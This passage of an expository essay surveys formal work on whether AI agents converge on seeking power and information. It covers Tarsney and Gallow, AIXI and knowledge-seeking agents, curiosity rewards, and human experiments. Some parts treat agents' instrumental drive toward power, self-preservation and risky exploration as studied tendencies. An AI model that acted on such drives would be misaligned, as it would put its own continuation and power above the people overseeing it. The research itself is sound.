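In the two-door case, an agent that doesn't look can give itself any chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, by choosing a door or picking one at random. The 60 percent sensor leaves this range unchanged. The 80 percent sensor widens it to between 0.2 and 0.8, which helps both an agent that wants the prize and one that wants to avoid it. If winning and losing were the only outcomes, every agent that preferred one to the other would use the 80 percent sensor.

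Now suppose the outcomes also include which door the agent opened. An agent that cares mainly about opening the left door has no use for a sensor. The 80 percent sensor still adds lotteries, so using it is strictly convergent but no longer absolutely convergent.

Strict convergence can be a very weak tendency. Suppose a free signal helps with 2 percent of possible goals and makes no difference to the rest. If the indifferent agents toss a coin to decide whether to look at it, 51 percent of all agents look, which is enough for strict convergence. But if looking has any drawback, the indifferent agents stop, and at most 2 percent of all agents still look. Tarsney acknowledges that information is almost never literally free, but does not calculate how much more likely agents are to choose power, leaving that for later work.

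Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations can be convergent in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets an equal chance of each of the other three. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An "easy to please" agent, for which three outcomes are perfect and one is worthless, prefers to rule out the worthless outcome, because this gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. A "hard to please" agent, for which one outcome is perfect and three are worthless, prefers to raise the perfect outcome's probability, because this gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can predict which situation a random agent will choose. Tarsney concludes that the convergence of power may have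 limited predictive use.

This limit applies to information as well. When an agent pays for a signal, it gains some lotteries but gives up those in which it keeps the payment. Neither set of available lotteries contains the other, so the result about free information no longer applies. Similarly, when agents can make only one of two inquiries, an easy-to-please agent would rather find out where the one disaster is, while a hard-to-please agent would rather find out where the one success is.

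Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. I don't think this carries over to information, because an agent can know exactly what will happen and still be unable to change it, like a farmer who has a perfect flood forecast but can't stop the flood.

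### Gallow's skeptical view

Gallow also starts from random desires but reaches a more skeptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires about whole possible worlds. The argument assumes that we expect every world to satisfy those desires equally well, that we consider a world as likely to beat that expectation by some amount as to fall short by it, and that learning how much Sia wants one world gives us no information about how much it wants another. Gallow proves that under these assumptions, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second.

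Gallow finds biases toward leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires, and having more choices later. There is no general bias toward cognitive enhancement, and there may be one against it, because Sia can't predict what it will choose once its mind has changed.

The same reasoning seems to count against following a sensor. Gallow measures how little a plan leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world it might lead to, adding the squares and taking the square root. If Sia opens the left door whatever happens, there are two possible worlds, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the result is 0.72. If it follows the 80 percent sensor, there are four possible worlds, with probabilities 0.48, 0.08, 0.32 and 0.12, so the result is 0.59. Following the sensor leaves more to chance, so it is less likely to be Sia's favorite plan.

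But Sia can do more after looking than follow the sensor. Without looking, it has two plans, left or right. After looking, it has four: open the left door regardless of the sensor, open the right door regardless, follow the sensor, or do the opposite. If Sia's desire for each world comes from the same bell curve, the best of the four plans with looking beats the best of the two without it more than half the time. So under Gallow's assumptions, Sia is still more likely to prefer a free look than not, though perhaps only slightly. This is an instance of the bias toward having more choices.

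Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about what counts as an outcome. For Gallow, a world in which Sia looked and won is different from one in which it won without looking, and Sia may care about the difference because it prefers not to know what the future holds, for example. Gallow treats desires for different worlds as independent, so a Sia with random desires cares as much about whether it looked as about whether it won. That assumption is strange for a cleaning robot, which probably cares about the floors and not about whether it read a sign. Tarsney allows that agents may have preferences about their own actions, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The same would apply to preferences about looking.

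Gallow also objects that it is trivial to call a cost-free ability valuable, since cost-free birthday candles are valuable in the same sense. Tarsney replies that the results also apply to things that aren't free. An agent will accept at least a small risk to reach a situation that extends its lotteries in every direction. This answers the charge of triviality, but doesn't show that real information is usually worth what an agent gives up to get it.

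Neither argument establishes that real agents have anything like random goals. Gallow calls for empirical work on what future systems are likely to want, and Tarsney leaves open whether their goals will be close to random. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who cite Gallow, consider it an open question exactly how strong convergence arguments are.

### Information that serves many goals

Almost any robot that moves around an office building needs to know which corridors are dead ends, how the doors open and how steep a ramp it can climb. Other information is useful only for particular goals. A cleaner needs to know where the mops are, and a thief needs to know when the guard takes a break.

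The convergence argument is much stronger for broadly useful information, meaning how the environment works and what the agent can do there. Such information helps with many goals, and the agent can use it repeatedly. Suppose a robot takes 20 minutes to learn the layout of a building, and knowing the layout saves 2 minutes per errand. The robot recovers the time spent learning after ten errands, whether it is delivering mail or cleaning supplies. If it has only one errand to run, it will finish sooner by setting off at once.

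Researchers who build general-purpose agents rely on the same distinction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, then adapt it to each task. Omohundro's claim that machines will want to model themselves also concerns broadly useful information, since an agent needs to know its own abilities to make almost any plan.

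This suggests a narrower prediction than the original conclusion. An agent that is new to its surroundings, will be acting in them for some time, and can easily look around will probably learn how those surroundings work, whatever its goal. The argument gives much less reason to expect it to learn who sits at which desk.

### Competent agents contain a model of their environment

Other work assumes that the agent is competent, not that its goals are random. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an accurate model of its environment can be recovered from its choices.

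The environment in their theorem has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent observes the current state and receives a goal, which is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

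The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 percent of attempts. The robot can press button A and then succeed if the door opens at most k times in the next ten attempts, or press button B and succeed if it opens more than k times. When k is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38, so a robot that makes the best choice presses B. When k is 3, the chance of at most three is 0.65, so it presses A. An experimenter who sees the robot switch from B to A when k reaches 3 can estimate that the door opens about three times in ten, without watching the door.

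If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for depth 10,001. For rare events, the agent's error can still be large relative to the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

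*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, as long as δ is below one half. It also shows that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough for deterministic agents in fully observed environments.

In the extension to hidden states, the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After its first choice, it can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by moving at random, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. It can also fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals without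 knowing how the states are connected.

These theorems show that broad competence requires knowledge, but not that a competent agent wants to acquire it. Richens and colleagues' test of their method illustrates this. They trained an agent on records of random movement through a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With longer records, the agent could handle deeper goals, and the model of the environment they recovered from its choices became more accurate. They recovered a good model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The agent had never chosen an action in order to learn something, because the random movements had already supplied the data.

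An agent can also get its knowledge from its designers or from other agents. It has to explore only when those sources leave out something it needs, as they might in an unfamiliar building. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent will need to learn some things while it acts if nobody can model its environment well enough in advance. An agent that starts with an accurate model is more competent from the start and has less reason to explore.

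## Agents designed to want knowledge for its own sake

An agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment usually has to explore to do well. The best-known theoretical agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment possible, and its only goal is reward, so it explores only as a means to reward. Other theorists later replaced the reward with a measure of knowledge and left the rest of the agent unchanged, creating agents whose terminal goal is to learn.

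### How much AIXI explores

AIXI follows the policy

π* = arg max_π Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

Here π is a policy, which can base each action on everything the agent has done and observed so far. ν is a possible environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including ones with random events. V(π, ν) is the expected total reward from following π in ν, with later rewards counting for less. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν, so the weight 2^(−K(ν)) halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. "arg max" picks the policy with the largest weighted sum.

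As AIXI acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The formula has no separate term for exploring, but a policy that tries something new and then uses what it finds scores higher if the find is likely enough to bring reward. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes a simpler agent that already knows the probabilities of everything its environment might do. That agent has nothing to learn about how its building works, but it may still have to check its current state, such as which wing the supply closet is in that day.

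*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of an AIXI-like agent simple enough to work out by hand. The agent has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 at every step from then on, or it never gives any reward. The agent assigns "never" a prior probability of 1/2 and each starting step i a probability of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), so there is a 1/4 chance that the second button gives rewards from step 0. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1.

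If the agent only presses the first button, its expected value is 0.5. If it tries the second button at step 0 and switches to the first if that fails, its expected value is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so it explores.

Suppose it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability of "never" is then 102/103. One more try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than the sure 1/2 the agent would give up, so it never presses the second button again. If that button does start giving reward at step 1,000, the agent will earn half the available reward from then on.

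This is consistent with Good's theorem, because pressing the second button can reduce the agent's reward. The agent also makes no mistake given its beliefs, but it can miss the fact it most needed to learn. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) gives the general result, which comes from Laurent Orseau and Jan Leike. For any agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, there is an environment in which the agent's value falls short of the best possible value by 1/2 from some step on. AIXI eventually learns how much reward its own behavior yields, but it may never learn how much other behavior would have yielded.

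In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter show something similar with an approximate version of the agent in a simulated maze. The agent explored much of the maze, found a tile that dispensed reward and settled there, although the maze also had a more rewarding tile that it had not found.

With a bad enough prior, AIXI may not explore at all. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) constructs such a prior from any computable policy, such as staying on a charger. Every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent stays on the charger but gives no reward after it leaves. Suppose the twins have 95 percent of the total weight. While the agent stays, it sees nothing that distinguishes an environment from its twin, so the twins keep that weight. The agent therefore values leaving at no more than 0.05 and stays if it values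 staying at even 0.06, although it might get a reward of 1 at every step across the corridor. Aslanides points out that a passive learner would overcome a biased prior like this with enough data. AIXI can't, because what it sees depends on what it does.

### Three utilities for knowledge

Orseau had a different complaint about AIXI, that somebody has to supply its rewards. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent that doesn't need anyone to supply rewards because its goal is to explore its world completely. There are now three main versions of this agent. In Aslanides' software, each differs from the reward-seeking agent only in the one line of code that defines its utility.

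Let w(ν) be the agent's current belief in environment ν, and let ν(e) be the probability of observation e in that environment. The agent's own probability for e is the average ξ(e) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e). When the agent observes e, its utility is

- −log₂ ξ(e) for the Shannon agent,
- −ξ(e) for the Square agent, and
- Ent(w) − Ent(w | e) for the KL agent, where Ent is Shannon entropy and w | e is the belief after seeing e.

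The Shannon and Square agents want observations that they considered improbable. The KL agent wants to become less uncertain about which environment is real, so its expected utility is the information it expects to gain about this. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The agent's expected utility also equals the average divergence between each environment's predictions and its own predictions.

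An observation can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, or because the environment itself is random. The Shannon agent's expected utility includes both:

Ent(ξ) = expected information gain + Σ_ν w(ν) Ent(ν).

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. In an environment without randomness this term is zero, so the Shannon and KL agents agree on the expected utility of each action.

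The robot that assigns each wing a probability of one half of containing the supply closet illustrates the difference. It can open a door to check for the closet, read the arrow that is right four times out of five, watch a screen that shows one of 256 patterns at random, or look at a blank wall.

| What the robot looks at | Shannon (bits) | Square | KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the closet door | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
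| The arrow | 1 | −0.5 | 0.28 |
| The random screen | 8 | −0.004 | 0 |
| The blank wall | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The Shannon and Square agents are indifferent between the door and the arrow, even though the door settles the question and the arrow leaves some doubt. They prefer the random screen to both. The KL agent ranks the door first and the screen no higher than the wall.

### What theorists have proved

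Orseau proved that the original agent is asymptotically optimal for a certain class of planning horizons, meaning that it eventually does as well by its own utility as any agent could from the same position. Aslanides reports later versions of this result from Orseau's *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014). These cover the Shannon and Square agents only in environments without randomness, but cover the KL agent in random environments too.

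In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) also proved that the KL agent learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take, does not count noise as information, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

The first result contrasts sharply with AIXI. Cohen and colleagues explain the idea behind it in their discussion of related agents. An agent whose prior has finite entropy can gain only a finite amount of information. Suppose two environments that the agent still takes seriously differ in what is behind a door. Opening the door then has a positive expected information gain, and such gains can't go on forever. Eventually the agent either has looked or has no important uncertainty left to resolve.

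But *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) notes that the result relies on assumptions about the prior and the horizon, and on an optimal policy existing. The result also covers only what could happen from the agent's present position, so if the agent made an irreversible choice earlier, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will know what the other option would have revealed. And the agent may not identify the real environment. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before then can rule out.

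The KL agent ignores noise for the same reason that the random screen scores zero. It avoids traps because an agent stuck in one has little left to learn. So an agent whose terminal goal is knowledge has an instrumental reason to keep itself in working order, much like Omohundro's chess robot. Presumably it would go through a one-way door if it expected to learn more on the other side than by staying. It can only avoid traps that its beliefs give it some reason to expect.

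None of these agents can run exactly as defined on a computer. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies the Shannon and KL agents with finite horizons. Its result for the exactly optimal policy uses a hypothetical machine that can answer questions no ordinary program can, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A policy within any fixed margin of optimal is easier to compute. It is limit computable, which means an ordinary program can keep revising its answer until it settles on a correct one, but nobody can tell in general when it has settled.

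### Watching noise

Aslanides tested approximations of the three agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One tile dispensed a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each time step. An agent could see which neighboring tiles were walls, but could tell the dispenser from an empty tile only by the rewards it received there. The agents planned six steps ahead, and each result is an average over 50 runs of 200 steps.

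In one experiment, Aslanides put a noise source next to the starting tile. The source produced random observations from such a large set that each one was less probable than anything else the agent expected to see. The Shannon and Square agents watched it for the rest of the run, while the KL agent explored the maze.

This can happen without an added noise source, because the dispenser is also random. In another experiment, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. Once the Shannon and Square agents found it, it was the only unpredictable thing left, so they stayed on it and collected more reward than an agent that was trying to maximize reward. Aslanides found that agent's poor score puzzling and could not rule out a bug in the planner. Still, an onlooker could easily have mistaken the Shannon and Square agents for reward seekers.

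Finding the dispenser also gave the KL agent all the information it sought. Every action was then worth zero to it, so it moved at random. It visited 77 percent of the maze on average, compared with 66 percent for each of the other two agents, and some of its lead came from this random movement.

When the agents also had to learn the layout and treated each tile as a separate unknown, the KL agent visited 99 percent of the maze, the Square agent 87 percent and the Shannon agent 73 percent. Finding the dispenser no longer revealed what was on the other tiles, and Aslanides and colleagues describe the KL agent ignoring the dispenser and continuing to explore. The Shannon agent probably did worst because its utility has no upper limit. The planning method requires one, and if the limit is poorly guessed, the agent misjudges very rare observations.

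The maze and the KL agent's utility were the same in both experiments, but the agent explored much more in the second because it was uncertain about more. Even when an agent wants only knowledge, how far it explores depends on what it considers uncertain.

### What exhaustive exploration does to an agent

AIXI can explore too little to find the best rewards, so Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds some of the KL agent's curiosity. It normally acts like AIXI, but it explores like a KL agent for a while when it expects to gain more information than a threshold, which gradually falls to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) went further in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. They proved that the value of their agent, Inq, approaches the best possible value with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided Inq's horizon is bounded. Nobody had known whether any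 agent could do this.

A year later, the same three researchers showed that, for any event, an agent with Inq's guarantee will either make it happen or permanently lose the opportunity to do so. The event they have in mind is the agent's own destruction. Their theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent presses a red button n times and then never presses it again, although it keeps getting the chance. There is a computable environment that matches the real one except that one more press would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would stop pressing the button in that environment too, and would always fall short of the best possible value there. This contradicts the guarantee. So the agent must keep returning to the red button, and to every other computable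 course of action of any fixed length, whenever the situation for it keeps coming up.

If one of those courses of action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunity disappears, and Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no such opportunity left incapacitated. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many other abilities before it had no way left to get itself destroyed. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents such as BayesExp, which approach the best possible value only on average over time.

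The guarantee offers little protection because it compares the agent with the best any agent could do from the same position, so an agent trapped in a pit counts as optimal.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes AIXI's willingness to stop exploring look more sensible. As a child, one of them wondered whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough. The child thought it unlikely and never tested it, but was bothered by the possibility of missing out on something enormous. An agent with Inq's guarantee could not leave such a question open.

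The theorem is about agents with a guarantee on reward, so it doesn't directly cover the KL agent. The KL agent can decline a dangerous experiment if it expects to lose more information by being destroyed than the experiment would provide. BayesExp and Inq also choose exploratory actions for information, but they decide when to start exploring based on how much there is to learn, regardless of how much reward is at risk.

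Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a trusted mentor, such as a human pilot, choose its actions for a while. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. A forum post by one of the researchers, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, says that exploration isn't safe and advises leaving it to a person or some other trusted party.

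### The alarm environment

An intrinsic reward is one that a designer adds for novelty, surprise or learning, separate from any reward for the task. Viteri and colleagues asked which intrinsic rewards lead an agent to collect the most informative experience. They studied the best possible policy for each reward, not whether a learning algorithm would find it.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing. If the alarm does ring, each successive delay is half as likely as the one before.

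At startup, the agent irreversibly chooses to inspect or play. If it inspects, it sees whether the alarm will ever ring, along with a random color, and the display then stays off permanently. If it plays, it sees a random digit and color unrelated to the alarm, and the display stays on. Display steps and alarm steps then alternate. At each display step, an agent that chose to play picks the digit with a button and sees it in a random color. At each alarm step, the agent learns whether the alarm is ringing now, whichever option it chose.

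Inspecting is more informative than playing in a precise sense that extends Blackwell's idea of garbling to whole histories. Someone with an inspecting agent's record could produce a realistic record of a playing agent by copying the alarm steps and tossing coins for the colors. The reverse is impossible because, however long the alarm has been silent, a playing agent's record looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any method of guessing the missing startup answer from that record would be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

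Yet several well-known rewards make playing the better choice. A count-based reward, for example, gives 1/√(N + 1) for an observation that the agent has already seen N times, so rarer observations earn more. An inspecting agent sees almost nothing but zeros after startup. Over 64 steps, its rewards total at most about 16, while an agent that plays and keeps choosing the digit 1 can expect about 24. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every scoring period of at least 64 steps, all the best policies under this reward skip the inspection.

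The Shannon and Square utilities have the same effect. The two options are equally surprising at startup, because each shows the agent one of four equally likely observations. Afterwards, the random color gives the playing agent another bit of surprise at every display step, while the dark display gives the inspecting agent none. The playing agent learns nothing from the colors, because it already knows how they are produced. The agent does better to play, however much it discounts the future.

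Empowerment is a reward for control, measured in bits by how much an agent's choice of actions can influence what it will later observe. The playing agent can choose the digit, which gives it one bit of control at every display step. The inspecting agent controls nothing it sees, so an agent that maximizes empowerment also plays. In a separate example, the reward was for spreading visits over as many states as possible, and every best policy moved to an uninformative state at random and stayed there.

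### Rewards for changes in belief

Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better. Viteri and colleagues tested four of them. When the probability the agent assigns to each possible world changes from q to p, the information reward is Σ p log₂(p/q), which has the same expected value as the KL agent's utility. The Brier reward is Σ (p − q)², the Hellinger reward is Σ (√p − √q)², and the Absolute reward is Σ |p − q|. If the agent discounts the future at all, all four rewards lead it to inspect the alarm.

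They disagree in another example, where the agent doesn't know the values of four random bits. It can see all four at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The formulas give these totals without discounting:

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

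An agent with the Hellinger or Absolute reward chooses to learn less, because several small changes in belief earn more than one big one. The information and Brier rewards avoid this problem because their expected total depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and at the end, so learning in smaller steps earns nothing extra.

Viteri and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that gives a positive probability to each of finitely many possible worlds. The agent's beliefs can be scored with any continuous, strictly convex function, which means roughly that a blend of two different beliefs always scores less than the two do on average. If the agent's reward is the total expected rise in that score, without discounting, a policy that explores strictly better always earns strictly more.

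The guarantee can fail with infinitely many worlds, and the alarm has infinitely many possible delays. A playing agent that has seen ten silent alarm steps assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to the alarm ringing later, and that probability keeps shrinking. Over unlimited time, a playing agent expects to gain 2 bits in total, the same as an inspecting agent. An agent with the information reward that doesn't discount the future is therefore indifferent between inspecting and playing. If it discounts even slightly, or has a deadline, it inspects.

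The researchers also construct a score that works for any set of worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of errors, where each error measures how badly the agent's record reproduces one experiment from an infinite list of experiments the agent might have done. Better exploration always raises this score, but no algorithm can compute it in general. In a test on 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version beat the Brier reward in 18, tied in two and lost in two. This is weak evidence of a practical advantage, because the researchers designed the comparison after looking at these cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over Brier.

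### Several goals under one name

All of these agents could be described as wanting knowledge, but they would behave quite differently in an office building. A Shannon robot might stop at the first television showing static, and an empowerment robot might stay by a panel of light switches. A KL robot would keep opening doors as long as it expected to learn from them, then wander without a goal. A designer who asks for curiosity without specifying which kind could get any of these robots.

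Even an agent with a well-chosen reward for knowledge may have to favor some knowledge over the rest. Viteri and colleagues describe a case with two unknown bits, in which the agent's first action reveals one and the other is lost forever. No policy explores strictly better than any other. If the two bits are equally uncertain, both choices yield one bit of information, so the KL agent is indifferent. Viteri and colleagues' own score can break the tie, but only because someone has already decided the weight of each experiment.

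## Telling knowledge wanted as an end from knowledge wanted as a means

Anyone who can read a KL agent's code can see that it wants knowledge for its own sake, because one line of the code defines its utility. An observer who sees only an agent's behavior needs a different test. One test is that an agent values information as an end if it gives up something else it wants to get information it knows cannot improve any of its later choices.

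The 60 percent sensor from the two-door case provides a simple test, because one reading never gives the agent a reason to switch from the left door. An agent that pays 0.01 for one reading and then opens the left door lowers its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.59. If it understood its situation, it must have wanted the reading for some reason other than the prize.

An observer can't easily confirm that the agent understood its situation. An agent that wrongly thinks the sensor is right 80 percent of the time expects the reading to be worth 0.2. An agent that plans to take a second reading is also behaving sensibly, because two readings together are worth 0.048. And the agent may have a later use for the reading unrelated to the doors.

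The criterion also applies to useful information. An agent that cares only about the prize should pay at most 0.2 for the 80 percent sensor, so if it knowingly pays 0.25, at least 0.05 of that is for something other than the prize. A refusal to pay proves less, because an agent that won't pay 0.01 for a useless reading may still value it at 0.005.

Some cases meet the criterion but are not quite love of knowledge. A patient with no treatment to choose may still pay to get a test result a day early, in order to stop worrying. The patient wants the result as a means to peace of mind, even though it doesn't improve any choice.

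### An agent preparing for a test

The criterion is hard to use mainly because an agent that wants information as an end and one that wants it as a means can make exactly the same choices. Frankel and Kamenica explain why in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (2019). They define the loss from uncertainty in a decision problem as how much an agent's expected payoff would rise if it learned the true state before acting. For the two-door agent, this is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

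Any measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent is certain, and that no signal raises on average, equals the loss from uncertainty in some decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica describe this theorem as basically a restatement of a well-known result.

The proof is easy to picture when there are two possible states. Plotted against the agent's belief, each action's expected payoff is a straight line, and the agent's best expected payoff is the upper edge of all the lines. Turned upside down, the measure of uncertainty is a bowl-shaped curve that reaches zero at both ends. Every straight line that touches this curve from below can be treated as an action, with the line's heights at the two ends as the action's payoffs in the two states. The upper edge of these lines is the curve itself, so the agent's best expected payoff is minus its uncertainty. If the agent knew the state, it would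 get zero, so learning the state raises its expected payoff by the original measure of uncertainty.

For entropy, these actions are forecasts. The agent has to report a probability for each state, and its payoff is the logarithm, in base 2, of the probability it gave to the true state. If the two-door agent reports a probability x for the left door, its expected payoff is

0.6 log₂ x + 0.4 log₂(1 − x).

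This is highest when x = 0.6, so the forecaster does best to report what it believes. Its expected payoff is then −0.971, which is minus the entropy of its belief. This relationship holds for any belief, so a signal raises the forecaster's expected payoff by exactly the expected drop in entropy, which means its value of information equals the information gain.

The 60 percent sensor is therefore worth 0.028 to the forecaster, but nothing to an agent that only has to open a door. The 80 percent sensor is worth 0.268 to the forecaster, and a look behind both doors is worth 0.971. An agent that wants bits for their own sake, and values each bit at 1, values each signal exactly as the forecaster does, so it ranks the signals in the same order and will give up as much to get each one.

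Frankel and Kamenica trace this account of entropy to J. L. Kelly in 1956 and the payoff rule to I. J. Good in 1952. Situations like the forecaster's are not rare. A gambler who splits a whole stake among the horses in a race, and values the money that comes back by its logarithm, ranks signals in the same way. An agent that chooses codes for the possible states to make its messages as short as possible on average also ranks them this way.

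The agent may also face the test alongside a task that the observer can see. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that every signal is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first is equivalent to the second plus an extra decision problem, with the payoffs added. Suppose the two-door agent receives the prize plus half the forecaster's payoff. The 60 percent sensor is now worth 0.014 to it and the 80 percent sensor 0.334. An observer who knows only about the doors will think that curiosity makes the agent overvalue information.

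Some kinds of curiosity can't be explained by any later decision the agent might face. Frankel and Kamenica prove that in a decision problem, the expected value of learning several things is the same whether the agent learns them all at once or one after another. The Absolute reward, which Viteri and colleagues studied, breaks this rule, because an agent with that reward would rather learn three bits one at a time than four bits together. No later decision would give the agent this preference, although a limit on how much it can take in at once might.

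An agent that wants information only for a task with limited stakes won't behave exactly like one that values bits as an end, either. The forecaster's possible loss is infinite, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability it gave to the truth approaches zero. But suppose an agent can lose at most 10 by acting on a wrong answer, and has a one-in-a-million doubt about the answer. Removing the doubt is worth at most 0.00001 to the task. The information gain is about 0.000021 bits, so an agent that values each bit at 1 would give up as much as 0.000021 for it, more than the task can justify. With a 1 percent doubt, the same agent would give up as much as 0.081, which the task could justify because removing the doubt could be worth up to 0.1. To use this difference, an observer would have to measure the tiny amounts an agent gives up and already know how much is at stake.

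In most cases, then, the observer needs to know independently what choices the agent expects to face. An experimenter can get this knowledge by controlling what happens next and making sure the agent knows what that will be.

### People who pay for useless information

The most direct test is to offer information that the agent can't use. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) did this in two experiments with 40 people each, reported in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. In every round, a participant had an even chance of winning 20 cents. Before the result appeared, the participant chose between two sets of five face-down cards, and a computer then turned over the chosen set one card at a time. In the informative set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. The colors in the other set were unrelated to the result. The researchers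 told participants that the result was already fixed and that their choice of cards wouldn't affect it.

The informative set was free in a quarter of the rounds and cost 1, 3 or 5 cents in the others. Participants paid only if they won, so nobody could lose money by choosing it. Someone who cared only about money would never have paid, because participants could do nothing with the information except wait for the result.

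In the first experiment, participants chose the informative cards in 43.95 percent of rounds and gave up 2.87 percent of their available winnings. The figures in the second experiment were 42.89 and 2.75 percent. A person who always chose the informative cards would have given up 11.25 percent, so participants mostly chose them when they were free or cheap. But even if everyone in the first experiment chose them in every free round, they must have paid for them in about a quarter of the other rounds.

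Some of those choices were probably careless, so Bennett and colleagues fitted two models that allowed for random errors to each person's choices in the first experiment. In one model, people cared only about money, while in the other they also disliked being uncertain for a long time. The second model fit 37 of the 40 people better, and it still fit better overall when the researchers left out the free rounds. The preference for information was also steady over the seven blocks, which makes it unlikely that people were just learning how the game worked.

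In the second experiment, the computer turned over a card every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. People chose the informative cards somewhat more often when the cards turned quickly, although the price mattered much more than the speed.

These results are good evidence that people sometimes pay for information they can't use, but they don't settle what those people wanted. Bennett and colleagues explain the choices by a dislike of prolonged uncertainty, but point out that a model with a bonus for information would make the same predictions. They suggest that brain recordings might distinguish the two explanations, because the brain processes pleasant and unpleasant things in different circuits.

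Beierholm and Dayan proposed another explanation, that people pay less attention while they watch uninformative cards, so that option comes to seem less valuable. As a precaution, Bennett and colleagues put a card with a white X in about one round in ten. Participants lost a dollar if they didn't press a key within 1.5 seconds of seeing it. This kept them from ignoring the cards altogether, but they may still have paid more attention to the informative set.

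Habit could also explain the experiment's result. Bennett and colleagues suggest that people may benefit from a general bias toward finding things out, because in everyday life it is often too hard to work out how a piece of information will be useful. Participants could have brought that bias into a game in which it had no benefit. They would then meet the criterion, since they knowingly paid for useless information, even if people have the bias only because information is usually useful.

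### Prices, finished tasks and changed tasks

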